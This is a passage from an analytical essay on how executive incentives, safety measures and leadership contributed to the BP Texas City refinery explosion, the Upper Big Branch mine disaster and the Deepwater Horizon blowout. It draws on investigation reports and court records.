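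On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the vice president for refining had raised the site's bonus scores because of their safety efforts. He added that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever. Two days earlier, the refinery had issued a safety plan with a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

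It is less clear how much Browne himself knew. The summaries written for him left out the worst of 2004, although executives who reported to him knew about it. As chief executive, he could have requested a single refinery's figures. At Massey, by contrast, Blankenship received daily reports of safety violations.

### The Telos survey

Workers at Texas City did not share the executives' confidence. In late 2004 the refinery's leader commissioned a study of its safety culture to get what he called the "brutal facts". The Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors. It reported in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

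The consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Senior contractors, who could compare Texas City with other plants in the area, pointed out many hazards that they said those plants did not have. Employees thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

The consultants also reported that meeting production and budget targets "gets recognized and rewarded before anything else". Workers saw the site's priorities as Zohar's theory of safety climate predicts, and the bonus weights show that they were right.

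Telos also found that managers attended to individual injuries because these, like budgets, counted for or against them in their current job. They considered it more acceptable to save money on the condition of the equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". Texas City had eight managers in the six years before the Baker Panel reported, or one every nine months on average. If a plant has a 1-in-10 chance of a major explosion each year, a manager who stays nine months has about a 92 percent chance of leaving before one happens.

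The consultants thought the refinery's leader was strongly committed to safety, but they said a lack of resources to deal with severe hazards undermined his commitment. His conduct supports their view. He asked for an unflattering study, circulated its results, accepted responsibility for them and argued with London over the 2005 budget. Yet he also took the injury rate as good news and enthusiastically passed on the higher bonus scores. He seems to be one of the sincere leaders whose mechanisms are missing, and the injury rate made it easier for him to overlook their absence.

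The Telos survey results were consistent with BP's own audits and the record of leaks, and only the injury rate conflicted with them. BP's executives heard the main findings in February 2005. A survey of fears cannot predict an explosion, however, and workers at a safe plant may also be afraid.

### What BP had learned at Grangemouth

BP had already received a warning about injury rates in 2000, when a power failure, a steam main rupture and a fire occurred at Grangemouth. Nobody died or was seriously injured, which the British safety regulator attributed to good fortune. The regulator concluded that BP had not adequately measured the potential for a major accident, partly because the company had drawn wrong conclusions from its rate of lost-time injuries.

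BP agreed, telling the regulator after the incidents that such rates could obscure other factors and "provide a false sense of security" when they were improving. The three BP engineers who wrote about Grangemouth in 2004 recommended that companies develop separate indicators for major hazards. They also reported that targets in managers' performance contracts had reinforced the cost-cutting at Grangemouth, and the contracts at Texas City still had the same fault.

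In response to Grangemouth, a task force made more than 800 recommendations for the complex, and in May 2001 BP issued a process safety standard for all its businesses. Managers at Texas City reviewed the standard and decided that their existing program already covered it, so they changed nothing. Bromley and Powell's distinction is useful here because a refinery can adopt a policy in good faith and still not reduce the hazard.

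A BP manager who worked at another British refinery at the time recalled that little information came out of the Grangemouth investigation, and that most of the lessons concerned only one of the three incidents. The Baker Panel suggested that BP's attention may have moved elsewhere because nobody had died. It called the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City "striking", but said no one knows whether learning the lessons of Grangemouth would have prevented the Texas City explosion.

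Grangemouth makes it harder to excuse BP's reliance on injury rates as an industry-wide mistake. Many companies relied on these rates, but BP had told a regulator, in writing or in meetings, why they could mislead. That knowledge stayed largely with specialists, while the executives who set contracts and approved bonuses kept using injury rates.

### The Baker Panel's verdict on leadership

The Baker Panel interviewed more than 700 people and examined all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP's executives had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave them false confidence. They had also authorized several process safety initiatives, including the 2001 standard, and apparently thought these were enough. The panel found leadership failures at every level of management responsible for the refineries.

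The Baker Panel's criticism of Browne was unusually personal. As chief executive, he was well known for speaking about climate change, and the panel had seen how much his evident passion could achieve. It believed that comparable leadership on process safety would probably have made BP's US refineries safer, but it found only a few statements by him on the subject, inside the company or in public. It described his magazine article after Grangemouth as a general plea to take safety seriously.

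Browne largely accepted the criticism. When the Baker Panel interviewed him in September 2006, he acknowledged that BP had not been clear enough about process safety and needed suitable measures for it. He said of the company's repeated audit findings that there had been "a stubbornness around getting things done". The next month he told employees that neither he nor BP had been passionate enough about plant safety. He also explained that BP's record on the industry's usual measures had led it to believe that it measured safety well.

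These admissions are weak evidence of what Browne believed before 2005, since he made them after the explosion, while a panel was preparing to judge his company. His explanation is still credible, because the reports written for him, the contracts and the bonuses all used the same few numbers.

The Baker Panel's claim about what Browne's passion would have achieved is more doubtful, and the panel conceded that it was judging in hindsight. Speaking often about process safety would not by itself have changed the bonus weights. Browne seems to have recognized this when he told the panel that "90 percent will be what we do, not what we say".

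### Whether companies should pay for safety

BP's bonuses rewarded cost control but did not account for explosions, so an obvious remedy is to add process safety to them. Sarah Maslen and Andrew Hopkins, sociologists at the Australian National University, examined this idea in *Do incentives work?* (2014), using interviews, observation and documents from 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They found discomfort with the suggestion that money might influence decisions about safety, but concluded that bonuses do influence managers' priorities.

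The conference paper *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (2014) explains the influence of bonuses without relying on greed. It contrasts the economist's assumption that people calculate their own advantage with sociological work on other motives. Managers also learn from a bonus target what their superiors value, and meeting it brings them approval and recognition. This would explain how a safety payment worth a tenth of the bonus could occupy so much attention at Texas City, and why a measure that carries no bonus looks unimportant even to someone who doesn't need the money.

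Maslen and Hopkins conclude from this that a company that pays bonuses for financial performance must also pay them for preventing major accidents. Their evidence is about what motivates managers. It does not show that companies with such bonuses have fewer explosions, which would be hard to establish because explosions are so rare.

The first argument against paying bonuses for good safety numbers is that an employee who loses money when a colleague reports an injury has a reason to discourage the report. BP's own investigators found no direct evidence that people at Texas City had deliberately concealed incidents, but thought the bonus might have reduced reporting. The Baker Panel shared this concern. A bonus for fewer leaks would have the same defect and would be worse for safety, because each reported small leak is a chance to prevent a large one.

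Another objection is that injury counts vary by chance. A plant that averages ten injuries a year will record fewer than seven or more than 13 in about one year out of four, even if its safety does not change, so a bonus based on that variation rewards luck. A bonus for avoiding explosions is no better, since a plant with a 1-in-10 annual risk of an explosion would pay it in nine years out of ten.

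In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Hopkins and Maslen examine these perverse consequences and consider which arrangements best direct attention to major hazards. BP's attempts to do this after the explosion show how important the choice of measure is. By 2006 all its US refineries were paying bonuses for "Great Days", which most of them defined as days without a recordable injury, an environmental incident or an effect on the local community. The Baker Panel did not consider this an effective measure of process safety, because it still relied on injuries. The panel preferred another measure that the refineries had adopted, the completion of action items from process safety audits.

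Paying for completed work rewards managers for something they can control, such as inspecting a pipe this year, rather than for whether a neglected pipe bursts this year or in 2030. Employees also lose nothing by reporting a leak. But the false closures at Cherry Point show that a refinery can record work as complete when it isn't, so the company needs someone outside the refinery to check. The size of the payment matters too. In the earlier example, even if the whole $1,000 safety payment went to action items, the payment for cutting costs would still be $5,000.

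Bonuses also explain only part of how a refinery is run. BP's US refineries all followed the same broad bonus framework, yet their workers described them very differently. In the Baker Panel's 2006 survey, 54 percent of operators at the Toledo refinery in Ohio disagreed that their managers showed through actions, rather than slogans, that process safety was a high priority, compared with 29 percent at Texas City and 12 percent at Cherry Point. The panel understood that Cherry Point's good culture largely dated from before BP bought the refinery. The bonus framework evidently did not destroy that culture, though the panel found serious process safety problems at Cherry Point too.

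Opponents of safety bonuses could accept most of Maslen and Hopkins's reasoning and still conclude that a company should drop these bonuses, provided it also stops rewarding the people who run hazardous plants for cutting costs. If managers infer from bonuses what their superiors value, a company that removed safety from the formula but kept cost would be telling them that only cost matters.

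## Production targets and orders: Massey Energy and Upper Big Branch

BP's executives relied on injury rates, but Don Blankenship of Massey Energy, the largest coal producer in Appalachia, received daily reports of safety violations. He also gave detailed orders to the managers of the company's Upper Big Branch mine in southern West Virginia, and many of those orders survive in writing.

### The explosion of April 5, 2010

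The mine's most productive section used a longwall shearer, a machine with large rotating drums that cuts coal as it moves along a track. On the afternoon of April 5 it was cutting sandstone as well as coal. Investigators from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) found that two of the shearer's bits had worn flat. Dull bits can leave streaks of hot metal on sandstone. Water sprays should have cooled those streaks and pushed methane away from the drums, but seven spray nozzles were missing and the water pressure was too low.

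Methane had probably seeped from cracks in the mine floor, and poor ventilation let it collect at one end of the longwall. Massey's roof control plan required two rows of extra supports in the tunnel there. The company had installed only one, and part of the roof had fallen and restricted the airflow.

The methane ignited shortly before 3 p.m. MSHA concluded that a miner switched off the shearer and that the nearby crew began to leave. About two minutes later, the flame reached a larger pocket of gas and caused a small explosion, which ignited coal dust that had built up over weeks and months. The dust explosion killed 29 miners, some of them about 5,000 feet from where the gas first caught fire.

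Enough rock dust would have kept the coal dust from exploding. Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA, led a separate inquiry for the governor of West Virginia. As McAteer, Beall and colleagues reported in *Upper Big Branch* (2011), Massey assigned two miners to rock-dust the entire mine, part-time and with faulty equipment. In the ten days before the explosion, miners completed only 11 percent of the requested rock dusting.

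MSHA judged that nobody would have died if Massey had prevented the ignition, the small methane explosion or its spread to coal dust. Preventing each of these took an ordinary precaution that was already required under mining law.

### Testing the claims for Safety One

Eight weeks after the explosion, Blankenship defended Massey in a letter to Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia. "Massey does not place profits over safety," he wrote. "We never have, and we never will." He said the company had more than 120 safety rules and equipment improvements that went beyond the law. It had also cut its rate of lost-time accidents, those that keep people off work, by 90 percent, and the rate had been below the industry average in 17 of the previous 19 years. The previous fall, Massey had won three Sentinels of Safety awards, which MSHA and the National Mining Association give jointly.

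Massey's safety rules belonged to a program called Safety One, or S-1. Blankenship said he had developed it after watching Ford commercials with the slogan "quality is job one". Production came second and was labeled P-2. In a 2008 deposition he described the S-1 manual as a reference book for work at the mines, though he said there was "maybe not" a copy at every mine. He also said Massey no longer kept a list of mines that complied with S-1, as it once had. Frank Foster, a former Massey safety director, testified that the company never certified a mine as compliant during his long tenure.

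Workers at Upper Big Branch gave McAteer and colleagues a similar impression. Denver Lambert, who had 34 years' experience, knew that S-1 and P-2 meant safety first and production second. When investigators asked whether managers ran the mine that way, he answered, "That's slogans." Gregory Clay, a purchasing agent who had worked there for 15 years, had never heard of the manual and thought the labels should be reversed. Bruce Vickers said that whether safety came first depended on the boss, as Zohar and Luria's work on supervisors would predict.

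These witnesses spoke after a disaster that had killed their colleagues, which may have influenced their answers. But Michael Ferrell, who had left Massey two months before the explosion, criticized the safety program more specifically, testifying that it required nothing significantly different from state and federal law. Blankenship's count of 120 could still be accurate if most of the additions were items like reflective clothing and protective boots, since these would hardly change how a crew mined coal.

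The claimed fall in lost-time accidents depends on complete reporting, and Massey's reports were incomplete. When MSHA audited Upper Big Branch after the explosion, it found twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported. If every Massey mine reported all its lost-time accidents at the start of the period but only half of them by 2009, a reported fall from 100 accidents to 10 would be a true fall from 100 to 20, or 80 percent. Massey could therefore have improved a great deal despite the missing reports. Its comparison with the industry is less secure, because doubling a rate that is somewhat below average can put it above average.

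The awards were genuine, but they went to two coal processing plants and a surface mine. No underground Massey mine won one in 2009.

Deaths are harder to leave out of the records than injuries. Blankenship called the 23 deaths at Massey mines in the decade before the explosion "about average" for such a large producer. McAteer and colleagues cite calculations by journalists at American University that Massey produced 17.5 million tons of coal per death from 2000 to 2009, while Peabody Energy, the largest US producer, produced 296 million tons per death. That difference is much too large for "average" to be accurate, though part of it may reflect the kinds of mines each company ran, since surface mines yield more coal per worker than underground mines.

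Four years before the Upper Big Branch explosion, in January 2006, a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners. Someone had removed a ventilation wall, so smoke entered the crew's escape route. Six days before the fire, a troubleshooter Blankenship had sent to look at the mine's conveyor belts wrote to him that managers had written in their safety reports that everything was fine, but "indeed it was not". The Massey subsidiary that ran Aracoma later pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges, including a felony.

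### How the priority reached the coal face

Section foremen at Upper Big Branch filled in production forms before, during and after each shift. They recorded the time for some tasks, such as loading coal and installing a row of roof bolts, in seconds. The foremen all appeared to know the "Six Key Numbers" that interested upper management. These were the rates of loading, hauling, dumping and bolting, the average depth of a cut, and the distance each mining machine advanced. None of the daily forms included a measure of safety, such as the amount of rock dust a crew had spread.

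Crews on the longwall reported their output every 30 minutes, and managers relayed the figures to company headquarters. If a foreman stopped production because of a dangerous condition, such as wholly inadequate ventilation, managers told him to write only "downtime". According to MSHA, managers also recorded some hazards in internal production and maintenance books but not in the official examination books, which inspectors and miners could read. One was the practice of removing water sprays from the longwall shearer.

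Much of what is known about Blankenship's own part comes from the *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2014). The grand jury alleged that he insisted on receiving the half-hourly reports personally, by fax at home on evenings and weekends, and that he approved or refused every hire, pay raise, contractor and capital expense at the mine. He once objected to spending $750 on a contractor to check equipment against freezing at a nearby mine, and wrote "Nonsense Giving Money Away" on the request.

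Trial evidence supports the general picture in these accusations. Wynn's opinion for the appeals court describes Blankenship's "close supervision of mine operations and staffing." Employees had told Blankenship that understaffing was a main reason for the mine's many violations. Massey nevertheless cut staff there less than two months before the explosion, and the court concluded that Blankenship would have had to approve the cut. Wynn told the facts in the light most favorable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do after a conviction.

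Blankenship often gave orders in short notes to the president of the mine's group, the post Chris Blanchard held. The table marks which orders were described as trial evidence by the appeals court or by the government in its 2017 Supreme Court filing, Wall, Wood and colleagues' *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. For the other notes, the table relies only on the grand jury's allegations.

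| Date | Order or comment | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Run coal, and worry about ventilation "at an appropriate time" | Trial evidence |
| March 2008 | "Do not cut any overcasts" | Alleged; jurors saw a similar order |
| March 2008 | Having so many miners on safety examinations and belt cleaning is "ridiculous" | Alleged |
| April 2008 | "Run coal. Don't bolt for the year 2525." | Alleged |
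| March 2009 | "You have a kid to feed. Do your job." | Alleged |
| December 2009 | Reopen a section without a lawful return airway | Trial evidence |

An overcast is a structure that lets one stream of air cross another without mixing. The condition of the mine suggests that managers followed the order not to build them. Massey often used airlock doors instead, which were cheaper and quicker to install. Doors leak, vehicles damage them, and miners can leave them open. Many employees and inspectors told McAteer and colleagues that they had never seen so many doors in a mine.

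The April 2008 note refers to roof bolts, which keep the rock above a tunnel from falling. The March 2009 note is about cost-cutting reports that had arrived on two different forms. When Blanchard objected to reopening the section in December 2009, Blankenship scolded him for "letting MSHA run" his mines.

In February 2009, according to the grand jury, Blankenship also ordered every Massey mine to cut its labor cost from $18 to $14 per ton of coal. The grand jury alleged that he knew Upper Big Branch could meet this target only by cutting jobs such as safety examination and cleaning.

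The omissions in Blankenship's messages also mattered. According to Niemeyer's (2021) opinion in a later appeal, *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship*, Blanchard agreed at the trial that Blankenship had constantly pressed him on profit and costs but had "rarely, if ever" mentioned the mine's hundreds of violations. A manager who knows that his boss reads the violation reports but hears nothing from him about them can reasonably infer that the violations are acceptable.

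Blanchard passed the pressure down in the same form. Miners said that crews who failed to finish a job found "nasty notes" from him at the start of the next shift. One foreman, Brian Collins, kept his crew from cutting coal for about an hour until the airflow was adequate. He told investigators that the next day a vice president suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Another foreman, Dean Jones, who later died in the explosion, shut down his section for lack of air. His wife said Blanchard then sent him a message to "get it in the coal".

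### What Blankenship knew

Blankenship received daily reports on safety violations, the appeals court confirmed. The grand jury alleged that he received about 249 of them from April 2009 until the explosion and made a practice of reading each one. From June 2009, the reports listed the standard that each group of Massey mines violated most often. In about 193 of some 210 reports, the Upper Big Branch group's most violated standard was the one against letting coal dust and other combustible material build up.

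Massey's reports avoided the main defect of BP's measures. They tracked conditions that cause explosions, arrived promptly, and reached the chief executive without subordinates merging them into a reassuring summary. But group presidents' pay did not obviously depend on them. In 2009 inspectors cited Upper Big Branch more than 500 times. The grand jury alleged that Blankenship, who set group presidents' pay, made the president responsible for the mine one of the best paid in the company that year, at about $450,000. Blankenship's compensation was about $17.8 million.

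Massey also had a target for violations. According to the grand jury, Blankenship received an internal "Report Card" for the third quarter in October 2009. Upper Big Branch had 168 violations against a target of 59, and Massey staff graded it "Failed". The target suggests that somebody at Massey wanted fewer violations, but the public record of the case does not mention any penalty for the failing grade.

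Blankenship also received a warning from Bill Ross, the safety official who later complained that supervisors were resisting the company's hazard elimination program. Ross raised his concerns in 2009, and a company lawyer summarized them for Blankenship in a memorandum that June. Ross described the attitude at many Massey operations as "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines", where footage is the distance a crew advances through the coal.

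Blankenship recorded many of his conversations, and prosecutors played some of the recordings to the jury. Wall and colleagues recount that in one, he said the memorandum would be a "terrible" document to have to produce in a lawsuit if Massey had a fatal accident. The remark shows that he understood what the memorandum implied, though a chief executive who planned to act on Ross's advice might have had the same worry.

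A citation is an inspector's allegation, and some of Massey's might have been overturned if challenged. The trial judge therefore let jurors consider the citations only as evidence of what Blankenship knew or intended. To prove that violations had occurred, prosecutors relied mainly on miners who had seen the conditions.

### Fines and the value of coal

Blanchard testified at the trial that there was an "understanding" at Massey that fines were cheaper than compliance. The grand jury's figures show how this could be true. In the first half of 2009, inspectors issued about 596 citations to the Upper Big Branch group of mines. Massey estimated the fines at $918,401, or about $1,540 per citation. At full productivity, the Upper Big Branch longwall could produce more than $600,000 worth of coal a day.

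Massey contested many violations and seldom paid the full penalty. By the time McAteer's panel reported in 2011, the company had paid 33.3 percent of the penalties MSHA proposed for Upper Big Branch between 2000 and 2009. The $600,000 is revenue, not profit, so the last row of the table assumes a 10 percent profit margin for illustration.

| | Fines paid in full | A third of fines paid |
|---|---|---|
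| Six months of fines for the group | $918,401 | About $306,000 |
| Equivalent in longwall revenue | 1.5 days | Half a day |
| Equivalent in longwall profit at a 10% margin | 15 days | 5 days |

This compares only scale, because the longwall was not yet running in the first half of 2009; miners were still preparing it that August. Whether fines were cheaper than obeying the law also depended on the cost of enough miners and time to comply, which is missing here. But if fines for a whole group of mines came to a few days' or weeks' profit from a single machine, they gave Massey little reason to stop that machine and clean up coal dust.

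Orders to close part of a mine were more expensive because they stopped production. MSHA issued 48 of them at Upper Big Branch in 2009, a rate nearly 19 times the national average. Massey reduced the risk of such orders by hiding violations. Guards at the mine entrance radioed that inspectors had arrived, and someone in the mine office telephoned the crews underground. According to the grand jury, crews in the most distant sections could have up to two hours to cover up violations. A jury later convicted the mine's security chief of lying to investigators about the warnings.

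The largest cost came after the explosion. MSHA imposed a $10.8 million fine, the highest in its history. *US Labor Department's MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause of Upper Big Branch Mine disaster* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2011) also announced an agreement worth nearly $210 million with Alpha Natural Resources, which had acquired Massey. That is roughly 350 days of the longwall's revenue at full productivity. In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, though they could still charge individuals. Blankenship had retired by then, and Alpha bore the cost.

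### Normalization of deviance

McAteer and colleagues explained the conditions at Upper Big Branch with what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which people repeat a practice that breaks the rules, nothing terrible happens, and the practice becomes normal. Vaughan had studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's rockets after earlier flights, but because those flights had returned safely, the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

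The panel saw the same process underground. When one section ran short of air, miners would "go get some air" by closing airlock doors or hanging a curtain. Managers changed the ventilation while crews were working, which was illegal. They sent young, inexperienced miners into chest-deep water to work on pumps, with no gas detectors or means of communication. One foreman entered gas readings in the official books without switching on his methane detector. These practices may have seemed less dangerous each time no explosion followed.

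Normalization explains the miners' behavior better than the managers'. People who see a practice as normal have little reason to hide it, but Massey's managers warned crews about inspectors and kept hazards out of the official books. They evidently knew that inspectors would not consider the conditions normal. Formal safety policy had separated from daily work, the first kind of decoupling, and the managers deliberately maintained that separation.

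Fear also kept the practices going. In the four years before the explosion, MSHA received no complaint from a miner about underground conditions at Upper Big Branch, although the agency had an anonymous telephone line. Many miners had signed agreements that gave them higher pay and bonuses for staying three years. If they quit or Massey fired them for poor performance, they had to repay the extra money. A miner who had already spent that money would find it hard to argue with a foreman.

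### The board's review

After the explosion, two members of Massey's board reviewed the company's leadership and safety record. *Internal Review Scorned Massey Image and CEO*, a National Public Radio report published by WEKU, describes their confidential 12-page document, which became public when a court unsealed it. The directors concluded that Massey needed "a new 'tone at the top'" to recover from the disaster and improve its safety. In November 2010 they recommended that Blankenship leave, and he announced his retirement ten days later. Meanwhile, the board was publicly calling the explosion a natural disaster.

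The directors also said they had found nothing "inadequate or deficient" in Massey's safety programs, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony about Safety One. They had not finished their investigation, and large shareholders were suing the board, so the directors had reason not to find fault with programs they had overseen. Their diagnosis also made the problem look easier to solve than it was, because a chief executive with a better tone would still have inherited production forms without a safety measure, too few miners to spread rock dust, and foremen who had seen Collins suspended.

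### The case for the defense

Blankenship has never accepted the official account of the explosion. In a letter to President Donald Trump after leaving prison, he argued that MSHA had forced Massey to cut the airflow to the miners, that natural gas had then flooded the mine, and that sparks from cutting sandstone had ignited the gas (Insurance Journal, 2017). The dispute is over what fueled the explosion. If it was only a sudden rush of gas, Massey's neglect of coal dust and rock dust would matter much less, and the disaster might look like bad luck made worse by a regulator.

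MSHA tested the gas theory and rejected it. The path of the flame, the pressures of the blast and the small amount of methane measured before and after the explosion did not fit a massive inflow. Gas had entered the mine through the floor in 2003 and 2004, but in small volumes that dispersed within days. MSHA had an interest in rejecting the theory, under which it was to blame. But McAteer's panel criticized MSHA for weak enforcement and still concluded that coal dust had carried the explosion. The miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, reached the same conclusion in *Industrial Homicide* (2011). Its investigators found that the crack Massey identified as the source of the gas soon closed into solid rock.

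The earlier gas leaks also weaken Blankenship's argument because Massey knew from them that gas could come through the mine's floor, and ventilation exists to deal with that gas. If Massey thought the regulator's ventilation plan was dangerous, it could have stopped mining.

Blankenship's complaint about regulators has some merit. MSHA warned Massey in December 2007 that Upper Big Branch might receive a special status for mines with a pattern of serious violations, but a computer program error prevented another warning in October 2009. The agency later disciplined several supervisors over their oversight of the mine, particularly of its ventilation plans. Massey still had a legal duty to ventilate the mine, regardless of the agency's failures.

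At his trial Blankenship offered a different defense. He acknowledged pushing for more coal at lower cost, but said he also took safety seriously and had led a successful effort in 2009, the hazard elimination program, to reduce citations at all Massey mines. Citation counts at Upper Big Branch give this claim some support. By the count McAteer's panel used, inspectors issued 515 citations there in 2009 and 124 in the first 95 days of 2010, a pace of about 476 a year, or 8 percent fewer. But advance warnings hid an unknown number of violations, so this small decline may not reflect any improvement in safety.

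Niemeyer summarizes interviews in which several of Blankenship's colleagues spoke well of him to federal agents. Steve Sears, who ran Massey's sales operation, said Blankenship pushed safety more than any other chief executive in the industry. Charlie Bearse, who oversaw a group of mines, said his own list of safety measures would have been half as long without Blankenship. Mark Clemens, a senior operations executive, said Blankenship had ordered an audit of injury reports after MSHA found unreported accidents. The men had been senior managers at Massey and had reasons to defend its record, but their accounts are specific enough to suggest that Blankenship did care about some kinds of safety. The accounts are compatible with the notes if he supported measures such as better equipment but resisted any that slowed the cutting of coal.

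In May 2010, the union's president, Cecil Roberts, asked a Senate subcommittee why Blankenship had not shut the mine down until managers corrected its problems. Blankenship controlled the company, knew of the violations and supervised the mine closely, so he could not plausibly claim, as many executives could, that he did not know about the danger or lacked the authority to act.

### The trial and appeals

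Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to violate mine safety standards and to defraud regulators, making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and securities fraud. They did not charge him with causing the explosion. His lawyers cross-examined Blanchard for nearly five days but called no witnesses. In 2015, after a six-week trial and about two weeks of deliberation, the jury convicted him only of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanor. Conviction on the other charges could have brought a sentence of up to 30 years, according to Claims Journal (2017).

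The judge sentenced Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for the offense. An appeals court upheld his conviction in January 2017. He left prison that May, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case later that year. Two other Massey managers, a superintendent at Upper Big Branch and the president of a company division, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct mine inspectors.

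Blankenship then learned that prosecutors had withheld documents his lawyers had requested. These included the interviews with Sears, Bearse and Clemens, and internal MSHA emails in which some employees expressed hostility to Massey and him. An internal Justice Department review faulted the prosecutors for failing to set up a proper search for material they had to disclose. A magistrate judge recommended throwing out the conviction. The trial judge agreed that the government had improperly suppressed the documents, but she let the conviction stand because she saw no reasonable probability that they would have changed the verdict.

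In December 2021 the appeals court sided with her. Five of the interviewed executives had not testified, but Blankenship had listed four of them as possible defense witnesses. Niemeyer reasoned from this that Blankenship already knew what his close colleagues could say. Other undisclosed statements would have hurt him. Blanchard, for example, had told agents that Blankenship "viewed violations as the cost of doing business".

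Blankenship's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a defendant should lose such a claim because he could have found the evidence himself. They said in their petition that the federal appeals courts were evenly split on the question (summarized in SCOTUSblog's *Blankenship v. United States*, 2022). The Court declined to hear the case on October 3, 2022, which left the misdemeanor conviction in place.

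## Authority over operations: BP's reforms and Deepwater Horizon

Unlike Massey's chief executive, who pressed his managers to keep mining coal, BP's next chief executive criticized his company's cost-cutting before he took over and promised safer operations. Three years later, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people.

### Tony Hayward's pledges

In late 2006 Tony Hayward, who ran BP's exploration and production business, told thousands of employees in Houston that the company's leaders did not listen enough to the people below them. He added that its management style had "made a virtue out of doing more for less", according to The Independent's *BP insists senior executive's outburst is not a veiled attack on Lord Browne*. The Irish Times' *New BP chief to focus on safety* reported that in December he posted a vision statement on BP's intranet calling for more work on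 safety and better performance. After BP chose him to succeed John Browne, he said he would be "focusing like a laser on safe and reliable operations" (*BP Takes It Slow and Steady*, 2007).

Safety and reliability usually go together, because equipment that breaks can hurt people and stop production. They conflict when a job is late and someone has to decide whether to stop it. Hayward became chief executive in May 2007, and by July he was telling reporters that BP's operational performance "is not good enough" and that its competitive results were disappointing, according to *BP to revamp company after disappointing earnings* (Izundu, 2007). The next year, BP listed its three priorities as safety, people and performance (BP, 2008).

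Demand for oil fell in 2008, and BP adopted another priority, "every dollar counts". The phrase appears in staff evaluations quoted in the *Chief Counsel's Report* of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. President Barack Obama created the commission after the blowout, and its chief counsel, the trial lawyer Fred Bartlit, led the investigation into the causes.

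Jordan Barab, a senior official at the safety regulator OSHA, told Fox News that he thought BP's attention to safety was sincere but did not always reach "the refinery floor". OSHA was in dispute with BP at the time, so he had little reason to flatter the company.

### What BP built and where it applied

BP responded to the Baker Panel's report on its refineries by introducing an operating management system from 2008, which set common requirements for how its businesses should run their sites and control risk. It also set up a central safety and operations function, and a committee on operating risk that Hayward chaired. BP's board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the Baker Panel, as an independent expert to monitor the company's progress on the panel's recommendations. Those recommendations concerned BP's five US refineries, so Wilson did not monitor its offshore wells.

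The Deepwater Horizon was a harder case for the management system because BP leased the rig from the drilling contractor Transocean, whose employees made up most of the crew. Only a handful of the 126 people aboard on the day of the blowout worked for BP. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Judge Carl Barbier found that BP's process safety system applied to the rig, though perhaps only by "bridging". In a bridging arrangement, the contractor's safety system stays in force and the two companies agree on how it fits with the client's.

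The system therefore formally covered the rig, but Bartlit's team found that its strongest controls ended when drilling began. Specialists from outside the project had to review a well's design before drilling could start, but no such review applied during drilling. BP's management-of-change process applied to departures from the approved well plan but not to changes in drilling procedures. The Macondo team used the process for three decisions after the Deepwater Horizon took over the well in February 2010. Almost every decision that Bartlit's team thought might have contributed to the blowout came during drilling.

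A 2008 BP review concluded that engineers and operating staff in the Gulf of Mexico did not fully understand major process safety hazards, and that people were missing warning signs before incidents. BP wrote stronger procedures for assessing risk and began introducing them in 2010, but they were not in place for the Macondo well.

BP could stop the rig when a check was clearly defined. In September 2009 its auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the Deepwater Horizon, and BP required certain repairs before it let the rig resume work. The rig restarted five days after the audit ended. By the end of March 2010, Transocean had completed 63 of the 70 corrective actions that BP was tracking. Bartlit's team concluded that poor maintenance had probably not contributed to the disaster, with the possible exception of maintenance on the blowout preventer, the assembly of valves on the seabed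 meant to seal a well.

### The blowout of April 20, 2010

By April 20 the crew had finished drilling the Macondo well, off Louisiana, and was sealing it so that BP could return later to produce the oil. Heavy drilling mud was holding the oil and gas down. Before replacing much of the mud with lighter seawater, the crew needed to know whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. They ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching whether it rose again. A rise could mean that oil or gas was leaking in.

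The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. Experienced Transocean workers attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed on a rubber seal in the blowout preventer. BP's two well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, accepted the explanation and declared the test a success. Everyone who later discussed the bladder effect with Bartlit's team or testified about it agreed that it does not exist.

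Mark Hafle, a BP drilling engineer in Houston, spoke by telephone that evening with Don Vidrine, one of the well site leaders. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, Hafle told him in essence that the test could not count as a success with inconsistent pressures. The call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer. Neither man ordered another test, and at 9:14 Vidrine told the crew to continue replacing the mud. The first explosion came about 35 minutes later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

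Transocean had a similar near miss in the North Sea in December 2009. A crew ran a negative pressure test, judged it successful and began pumping seawater. Gas then entered the well, and the crew shut it in just in time. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail", but only its North Sea crews discussed it. The lesson did not reach the Deepwater Horizon crew, just as the lessons of the Grangemouth incidents had not reached the people at BP who needed them.

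### Who made the decisions

The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, most of which saved time. It judged that a less risky alternative was available for each.

| Decision | Who made it | Saved time? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers, devices that keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it | BP onshore | Yes |
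| Pumping foamed cement without waiting for stability tests or redesigning it | Halliburton onshore, perhaps with BP | Yes |
| Not running a cement evaluation log, a survey of the cement's position and quality | BP onshore | Yes |
| Using leftover leak-plugging material to separate the mud from the seawater | BP onshore | Yes |
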